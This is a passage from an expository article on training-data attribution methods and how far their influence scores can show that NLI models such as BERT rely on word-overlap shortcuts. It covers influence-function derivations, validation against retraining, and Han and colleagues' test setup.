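# Training-Data Attribution as Evidence for Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks

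## Shortcuts, artifacts and the question put to the training data

Training-data attribution methods score training examples by their effect on a neural network's behavior, such as a single prediction. Researchers have used these scores to look for shortcut learning, in which a network performs well by relying on an accidental regularity in its training data instead of learning the task. If the highest-scoring examples share a suspicious feature, that is some evidence that the network used the feature, but the strength of the evidence depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

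Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit the labelled examples. Often more than one rule fits. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind but guessed at random when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels would also have fitted the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on pictures of the same kind could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

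Developers normally split a dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so an accidental pattern that is common in one is also common in the other. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes this kind of test but fails on data that differ systematically from the original dataset. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

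The hidden gap can be large. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm was to beat another on a given problem. The model explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems (R² = 0.85). R² fell to 0.23 when they distorted the problems in a way that leaves both algorithms' behaviour unchanged.

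### Word overlap and entailment

Much of the early work on attribution and shortcuts used natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the pair as entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. A standard training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), with about 393,000 pairs from ten genres of text. Its makers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

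Workers who write hypotheses in bulk develop habits, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows that these habits can give away the label. In SNLI, an older dataset built on image captions, contradictions often contain words like *nobody* and *no*. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a purpose clause, and entailed ones tend to replace a specific word with a more general one, such as *dog* with *animal*. A simple text classifier that never saw the premises got 67.0% of SNLI labels right, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

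Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts. One of them is copying, as some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others, and MultiNLI showed a similar trend. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 supported the rule that complete overlap means entailment, and 261 contradicted it. Even those 261 may do little to stop a model from learning the rule, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle those 133 with a separate crude rule about negation and still keep the overlap rule.

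Pairs with complete overlap make up well under 1% of the training set, but partial overlap is common. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that about 39% of MultiNLI's entailment pairs share more than half the words of the shorter sentence. The odds of entailment are 3.18 times as high with such overlap as without it.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, to find out whether models had learned the overlap rule. Every word in each hypothesis also occurs in its premise, but exactly half the pairs are entailments. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that applies the overlap rule answers "entailment" for every pair, so it gets all the entailments right and all the other pairs wrong.

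BERT, then a leading language model, came close to that. Trained on MultiNLI, it scored 84.1% on that dataset's test set. On HANS, it was almost always right when the correct answer was entailment but scored far below chance when it was not, including 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers who answered a portion of the same test did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailments and 77% of the rest right.

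Researchers still use HANS, and the results suggest that the weakness has shrunk with better models but not disappeared. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, BERT scored 52.4% overall, where chance is 50%, and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 74.5%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) tested newer LLaMA and Qwen models on HANS after fine-tuning them on a small part of MultiNLI. The paper's training method raised their scores, mostly on the non-entailment pairs.

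### What counts as an artifact

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let f(x) be 1 if the input x has some feature and 0 if it does not; for instance, 1 if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Let D be the distribution that the training data come from, crowd workers' habits included. Let D* be the ideal distribution of the task that the data should represent. Then f is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. In symbols,

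$$P_D(y \mid f(x)=1) \neq P_D(y) \ \text{ for some } y, \qquad P_{D^*}(y \mid f(x)=1) = P_{D^*}(y) \ \text{ for all } y.$$

A core feature is relevant to the right answer wherever the task comes up. In NLI, the core feature is whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true.

The condition on D* excludes features that predict the label because they are part of what the task measures. In film reviews, *excellent* goes with a positive label even in a collection free of artifacts, but a count over the training data alone would still flag it. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline screens on training correlations, and on each of two sentiment datasets it flagged ten patterns, nearly all of them ordinary words of praise or complaint.

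Nobody can sample D*, and on a strict reading word overlap may not count as spurious. Even in an ideal collection, sentences that share all their words would probably entail each other more often than sentences that share none. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by conditioning on the core feature. They call a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. This definition is hard to apply to NLI, where the meaning of the two sentences nearly determines the label, so overlap can add little even in training. A looser reading is good enough in practice. Overlap is more strongly associated with entailment in MultiNLI than the task warrants, and HANS is a sample constructed so that complete overlap doesn't help predict the label.

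An artifact is a property of a dataset, and it can exist even if every example is correct. The label on a copied hypothesis is usually correct, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is the proportion of such examples that share a label. A shortcut is a property of a model, a decision rule learned in training that relies on an artifact. A model relies on the artifact in an input if changing only the artifact would change the model's output.

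### Four claims about one artifact

Take BERT trained on MultiNLI, and one HANS pair that it labels as entailment. An investigator who suspects word overlap might be asserting any of these:

- Presence: overlap goes with entailment in the training data, more than the task warrants.
- Encoding: BERT's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from a pair, carry information about how much the two sentences overlap.
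- General reliance: across many pairs, BERT's output would change if the overlap changed and the rest stayed the same.
- Reliance in this prediction: BERT's output on this particular pair would change in that way.

Counting methods such as odds ratios can establish whether a dataset contains a shortcut, given some view of which correlations the task warrants. So can a hypothesis-only classifier. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that such a classifier is a different model from the one under suspicion, so its score measures only the shortcuts available in the dataset, not whether the suspected model uses them.

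Gururangan and colleagues did try to show that models rely on the artifacts, beyond showing that the data contain them. They split the test sets into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and pairs that it got wrong (hard), and ran full NLI models on both. The best of three models scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. Pairs with a guessable label may also be easier for other reasons, and 64.1% is far above what guessing would give.

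Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models ignore context. They started from pairs whose label a crude classifier could guess, rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the sentence with the suspected artifact alone. A model that looked only at that sentence would have kept its old answers. On 600 edited examples, RoBERTa mostly followed the edits. Its accuracy was over 70% for every kind of label change except SNLI pairs edited from neutral to entailment, where it was 42%. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, since a model can follow the context in most pairs and still rely on an artifact in the rest.

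Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by swapping each premise for a random one, which should make the correct answer "neutral" in nearly every case, and counting how many predictions changed. Across ten datasets in four tasks, reliance on artifacts varied mainly with the dataset, and some datasets with strong artifacts produced models that did not depend on them. Test accuracy did not indicate reliance either, since GPT-3 became more accurate but less sensitive to the swapped part as it received more worked examples in its prompt.

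Ravuru and Srivastava give the clearest reason why counts over the training data cannot establish reliance. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, and found differences that counts over that shared dataset cannot explain. For each of ten features that correlate with a label in MultiNLI, they had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the feature while preserving the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. The three on which they differed are all patterns of negation and absolute words associated with contradiction, with odds ratios from 3.35 to 8.05. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points and RoBERTa's by less than 3.

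The same experiment supports the overlap explanation. Editing away overlap of more than half the words cut the probability of entailment by 13.2 points on average, and the feature passed the test for reliance in both models. That figure is an upper bound on the feature's effect, because the edits often removed several related features together. The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test in both models, probably because there were too few examples rather than because the models don't use it. It occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, and its average shift of 7.4 points is about the size of others that passed.

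To test whether a model encodes a feature, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the feature from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had just answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% by chance. BERT's failure on HANS may also involve information that it encodes but doesn't use. It got every subject-object swap wrong, although McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects.

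Showing that a model generally relies on a shortcut requires testing its behaviour over many inputs, for example with HANS, premise swaps or averaged edits. HANS is a somewhat indirect test because it compares different sentence pairs instead of changing the word overlap within a single pair.

The direct test of whether a single prediction relied on word overlap is to reword the hypothesis so that it shares fewer words with the premise but keeps its meaning, and see whether the answer changes. Average accuracy can't replace this test, because BERT's behaviour varied from one construction to the next. It got 39% right on HANS pairs that turn two joined subjects into a subject and an object ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% on the subject-object swaps. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model avoided the overlap rule, which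 gives correct answers on half of HANS.

### What attribution adds

Editing an input can establish that a prediction depends on overlap, but not where that dependence came from. Saliency maps, which highlight the words in a test input that mattered most to the output, have the same limitation. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) object that these maps may show a developer which words were important but not why.

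Training-data attribution explains a model's prediction on one test input by scoring each training example on how the prediction would differ if that example had been absent or had counted for slightly more. Retraining the model once per example would give these scores, but that takes too much computation for a large dataset, so most methods estimate them, often with influence functions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought these functions to modern networks. The training examples are then ranked by score, and those with the largest scores, positive or negative, are the influential examples for that test input.

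Han and colleagues saw that such a ranking might expose artifacts. In one of their cases, BERT correctly labelled a HANS pair as entailment, and the training examples that most supported the answer included a pair whose hypothesis repeats its premise word for word. This invites the inference, central to the rest of this subject, that the model used the artifact, since the influential examples contain it.

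If BERT learned from high-overlap entailment pairs that overlap means entailment, attribution for a high-overlap test input should identify those pairs. This pattern would suggest that the model relied on overlap for that prediction, or relies on it generally if the pattern recurs over many test inputs. But the argument infers a cause from the pattern, so its strength depends on how much more likely the pattern is when the model relies on overlap than when it does not.

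A pair that repeats a sentence word for word is also a valid entailment, so it contains both the artifact and the core feature. A model that had learned only sound inference might also rely on it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe the general limitation that attribution identifies training examples but not which aspects of them mattered.

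## How influence scores are computed and how accurate they are

The influence formula that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks comes from robust statistics, where researchers have used it since the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Most of the method's later problems come from one step in its short derivation.

### The derivation

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, each an input x with its label y. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that grows as a model with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct label of z. The trained parameters θ̂ are those with the lowest average loss:

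$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(z_j,\theta).$$

Now give example i a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\{R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)\}.$$

The gradient, written ∇, lists the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. At a minimum it is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

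If ε is small, the new parameters are close to the old ones. Call the difference Δ and replace each term by its first-order approximation around θ̂. The term ∇R(θ̂) drops out because θ̂ already minimises R, and products of ε and Δ are too small to matter. That leaves

$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

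H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of R's second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter. It measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The extra weight pushes the parameters along −∇L(zᵢ), the direction that lowers the loss on example i. H⁻¹ scales this push so that the parameters move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and only a little in directions where moving would raise the loss on the other examples.

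The chain rule carries this change to the test input:

$$\mathcal I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\left.\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence score. Example i is helpful if its score is negative, because extra weight on it would lower the test loss, and harmful if its score is positive. Deleting an example amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted leave-one-out effect on the test loss is −1/n times the score. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) leaves out the minus sign, which makes helpful examples positive. To explain a prediction, right or wrong, an investigator can use the model's own answer as the test label. The helpful examples are then the ones that support that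 answer.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, shows what goes into a score. With two labels coded as +1 and −1, and with p for the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label, the formula becomes

$$\mathcal I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y_i\,(1-p_{\text{test}})(1-p_i)\;x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x_i.$$

The residual 1 − pᵢ measures how badly the model fits the training example. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, after H⁻¹ has adjusted for the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang tested the effect of removing the residual and H⁻¹ in turn, using a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the residual, many examples with almost no influence got high scores. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 looked helpful for a test 7 and every 1 looked harmful, although many of the 7s were harmful.

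The residual also appears in deep networks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model assigns to the training label. An example with p at 99.9% therefore gets 1/500 of the score of an equally similar example at 50%. This is a problem when looking for shortcuts, because the examples that fit a shortcut are often the ones the model fits best. Badly fitted examples, by contrast, can rank high for many unrelated test inputs, and a variant called relative influence is meant to correct this.

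### Adapting the formula to deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss surface has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, because their loss surfaces have many low regions and developers often stop training early. H may then have flat directions, which leave it with no inverse, or downward-curving ones, which mean that any inverse doesn't describe a minimum. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal and inverts H + λI instead. Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For common losses, G has no downward-curving directions, so G + λI always has an inverse. K and Søgaard found that small changes in λ altered the scores a lot.

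Size is the other obstacle. GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Fortunately the score needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, the test gradient. Koh and Liang compute this product once per test input and then multiply it with the gradient of each training example. To get it, they use iterative methods that never write H down, since multiplying H by a vector costs about as much as computing a gradient. One of these methods, LiSSA, starts from the vector v and repeats the update

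$$r_j=v+(I-\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1},$$

where each H̃ⱼ is an estimate of H from a few randomly chosen examples, with the loss scaled so that the series converges. According to Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, LiSSA often needs thousands of such steps for an accurate answer.

Factored approximations avoid the iteration. EK-FAC, a widely used one, ignores interactions between layers. It approximates each layer's block of G by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two of 10⁶ each, and only the two small ones need to be inverted. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each of the directions these matrices define.

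A third way to reduce computation is to compute scores using only some of the parameters. Koh and Liang froze all but the top layer of an image network, which left them with logistic regression on fixed features. *Bergson*, a software library for attribution (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), supports a similar restriction to LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers can fine-tune in place of the full model. Neither restriction loses anything if the other parameters stayed fixed in training, but otherwise the scores miss the examples' effects on those parameters.

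### Other ways to score training examples

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of asking what would happen at its end. A training step on example i moves the parameters by −η∇L(zᵢ), where η is the step size, and so lowers the test loss by roughly η times the product of the two gradients. In practice, TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_K:

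$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_k).$$

Positive scores now mark helpful examples. With only the final checkpoint and no step size, this becomes the plain gradient product, Grad-Dot. Gradient cosine also divides by the lengths of the two gradients:

$$\cos(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\frac{\nabla L(z_i,\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\rVert}.$$

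The division cancels the residual, so a well-fitted example can rank as high as a badly fitted one. The result also no longer estimates the size of any effect.

Datamodels, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, need no gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets S of the training data, record each model's output on the test input, and fit a linear function to the results:

$$f(z_{\text{test}};S)\approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i.$$

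The weight wᵢ, the score of example i, estimates how much the output changes on average when that example is included in a random subset. This is close to what an investigator wants to know, but computing it takes a huge number of training runs.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, aims at similar predictions with far fewer models. It treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, takes the gradient of the log-odds for each example, and uses a random projection to compress that gradient into a short vector φ. The problem is then close to logistic regression on the vectors φ, and the score is

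$$\tau_i=\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of all training examples. Similarity and residual are both back, but the matrix to invert is now small. Averaging over several independently trained models improves the scores.

Some attribution methods are not based on an effect of training. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models. It describes some methods that use a model's internal states and others that only match words. A word-matching score could rank high-overlap training pairs first for a high-overlap test pair even if the model had never used overlap, so it would be poor evidence that the model uses overlap as a shortcut.

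### Comparing scores with retraining

The direct way to check an influence score is to delete the training example, retrain the model and compare the actual change in test loss with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression model trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They tested the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then repeated the check on a convolutional network, a common type of image model, that had not fully converged. For its 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, and the retraining started from the trained parameters instead of from scratch.

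Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, which ruled out the approximate inverse as a source of error. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

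On MNIST, they compared predicted and actual effects for the 40 most influential examples of the test image with the highest loss. The rank correlation was 0.87 for the small convolutional network but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for one with median loss. Correlations for the small network also ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, so a good result on one or two images is little guarantee of accuracy on others.

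Basu and colleagues also tested ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they chose. The retraining itself is suspect, because two more passes over the complete training set changed the loss on one of these test images by 0.679, which could easily obscure the effect of removing one training image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined both the validation procedures and the scores.

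The most useful account of the mismatch is from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the gap between a score and full retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different low region of the loss surface, while the formula only describes movement from the current parameters.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
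- If training stopped early, retraining changes the model partly because it trains for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver only approximates the inverse.

The first three dominated in the neural networks they tested, including a small language model. Bae and colleagues argue that these three are not really errors, because the scores estimate something other than the result of retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and it is the solution of a different optimisation problem:

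$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j(\theta,\theta^{s})\;-\;\varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^2.$$

θˢ denotes the final parameters, whether or not training had converged. Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence that penalizes changes to the network's output on training example j. The middle term raises the loss on example i, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The PBRF therefore describes how the trained network would change if it unlearned one example while otherwise changing as little as possible.

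Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples from MNIST and compared the influence scores with three reference measures. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
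| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These figures are rough because each experiment deleted only 20 examples. Random examples are also a hard test, since most have almost no effect to predict. This may be why Basu and colleagues often got higher correlations when they looked only at the most influential examples. Still, the difference between the first and last columns is large and consistent.

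Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF view when they applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents this view as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. The PBRF view limits what a score can show about shortcuts. A high score for a copied entailment pair suggests that the finished network's answer is sensitive to that pair. Whether the network would have learned the overlap rule without the pair depends on the whole training run, and the first column of the table gives little reason to trust the scores on that question.

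### Random seeds

Two training runs on the same data give different networks if the random initial parameters or the order of the examples differ. K and Søgaard measured how this affects the scores. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, changing only the initial parameters between runs, and correlated the scores that each test image received in different runs. The average correlation was 0.02 for influence functions, 0.78 for TracIn and 0.96 for gradient cosine.

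For the actual leave-one-out effects, the correlation between networks was 0.04, so even a perfect estimate of those effects in one network would have been nearly useless for predicting them in another. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. The most stable methods, including gradient cosine, were the worst at finding deliberately corrupted training examples. Investigators read the top of the list, where even gradient cosine was less stable, and two runs shared only about 55% of the top tenth. K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several runs.

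Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effects of single examples can be distinguished from this noise. They used small training sets (150 images of three digits, and 500 from CIFAR-10) so that they could examine every combination of training and test image. For each combination, they used a t-test to compare the test loss of 50 versions of the network trained with the training image and 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 consisted of the last five checkpoints from ten runs. With different initial parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10, so many of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When the initial parameters were fixed and only the order of the data changed, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. A few combinations showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen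 and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those.

The influence scores for a particular network come from that network's own gradients, which is some reason to ignore other seeds when explaining it. But retraining without a given example could produce different networks, depending on the random choices made during retraining. Showing that the training data tend to produce a shortcut requires several seeds.

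### Groups of examples

A single sentence pair is unlikely to teach a model that word overlap means entailment, so it makes sense to measure an artifact's influence over the group of training examples that contain it. The group's predicted effect on a test loss or prediction is the sum of its members' influence scores. This sum may be inaccurate, because the derivation holds only for very small changes in the weights given to training examples.

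Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that summed influence scores rank groups of training examples well by the effect of removing them. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar inputs, and others consisted of examples with high scores for the same test input. They removed each group, retrained the model, and found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. The predicted effects often differed greatly in size from the actual ones, and were usually too small. They also grouped MultiNLI's examples by the crowd worker who wrote them, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

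All these models were logistic regressions, and the one for MultiNLI got only 50.4% of its test pairs right, so the result may not hold for a model like BERT. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the result even for linear models, and they constructed artificial cases in which the predicted effect has the wrong sign. In a small neural network, Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that adding up individual scores ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates several times. A summed score for a neural network is therefore a reason to remove the group and retrain, as Han and colleagues did with influential examples for BERT, but it can't replace that test.

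### Accuracy of recent methods

Because the effect of a single deletion is so often lost in noise, recent work mostly tests attribution on larger changes to the training set. The usual yardstick is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which *FrED* (2026) describes as a test of counterfactual prediction. Researchers draw random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, train a model on each and record its output on the test input. For each subset they also add up the attribution scores τᵢ of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

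$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z_{\text{test}};S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

A score of 1 means that the sums put all the retrained models in the right order, and a score of 0 is no better than chance. How well a method performs depends on the measure used. In the *dattri* benchmark (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), every method did about as well as chance at predicting leave-one-out effects in neural networks, but several beat chance on the LDS, TRAK by a wide margin.

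Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets, and computed each attribution method's average LDS over 50 test passages. EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar, a related method that compresses the gradients, scored 0.18. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each, scored 0.39, and MAGIC scored 0.98.

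MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom's paper *MAGIC* (2025), differentiates through every step of training to compute the rate at which the output on a test input responds to the weight of each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this rate a metagradient. Influence functions estimate the same kind of derivative, but they assume that training reached a unique minimum, and MAGIC does not. Like influence functions, MAGIC extrapolates linearly from tiny weight changes to complete removal. Its near-perfect score therefore suggests that the extrapolation was not the main problem, at least for fine-tuning of this kind. This agrees with what Bae and colleagues found for single deletions.

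For each test input, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also requires a mathematically smooth training procedure and access to the intermediate states of the training run. If a company has released only the finished model, investigators can therefore use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they carry out themselves. The results apply to one specific model, with its random choices held fixed, so investigators still need to look at several seeds.

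MAGIC works on larger models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on text that included hazardous biology and used MAGIC to score every token, roughly a word or part of a word. When they removed the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Methods that need less computation have improved too. Yu and colleagues taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 language model, so that they knew which training documents had taught it each answer. Standard gradient methods often failed to find those documents, and TRAK's success rate fell almost to zero when Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question. They traced much of the failure to the residual, which gives little weight to the words the model has learned best, and to averaging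 over all the words in a document. Across several methods, using log-odds gradients and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

A high LDS does not show that influence scores can predict the effect of removing an artifact entirely, because random subsets almost never lack an artifact altogether. A random half of MultiNLI, for example, would contain about a thousand of the 2,158 entailment pairs with complete overlap, probably enough to teach the same rule. The general reason, given in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), is that training sets whose parts combine in quite different ways can produce identical individual scores.

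### One number for the whole example

Even a perfectly accurate score measures the effect of a whole training example, not how much each feature contributed. In the logistic regression formula, the similarity factor is a sum over features. Suppose the only features are word overlap and real entailment, H is the identity matrix, and the test pair has both features. A training pair with only overlap then gets the same score as one with only entailment, provided they have the same label and the model fits them equally well. A pair made of a sentence and its copy has both features, so with the same label and fit it gets twice that score.

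The model's current weight on overlap doesn't appear in the similarity factor either, except indirectly through H. The overlap-only pair can still have a high score when that weight is zero, because counting the pair more in training would start to give overlap some weight. The score measures how the prediction would respond to a change in the training data, not how much the model currently relies on a feature.

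## The test for a suspected artifact among influential examples

HANS can show that a model tends to answer "entailment" when two sentences use the same words, but this average behaviour doesn't show how much the model relies on word overlap in each individual example. To find out, Han and colleagues proposed identifying the training examples that most influenced a single prediction and checking whether the suspected artifact is unusually common among them.

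### Scoring the training pairs

They fine-tuned BERT-Base, a 12-layer version of BERT, on 10,000 random MultiNLI pairs, changing only the last four layers and the output layer. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "non-entailment" label, as HANS does. The model got 84.6% of MultiNLI's development pairs right. They used 30 HANS pairs as test inputs, one for each of the dataset's 30 sentence patterns.

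For each test input, they used LiSSA to estimate the influence of all 10,000 training pairs, with 2,500 steps and a damping constant of 0.003. This took about ten minutes per input on one graphics card. They explained the model's answer, whether or not it was correct, and flipped the sign of the usual score so that examples with positive scores support the answer and those with negative scores oppose it. They then rescaled the scores for each test input to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

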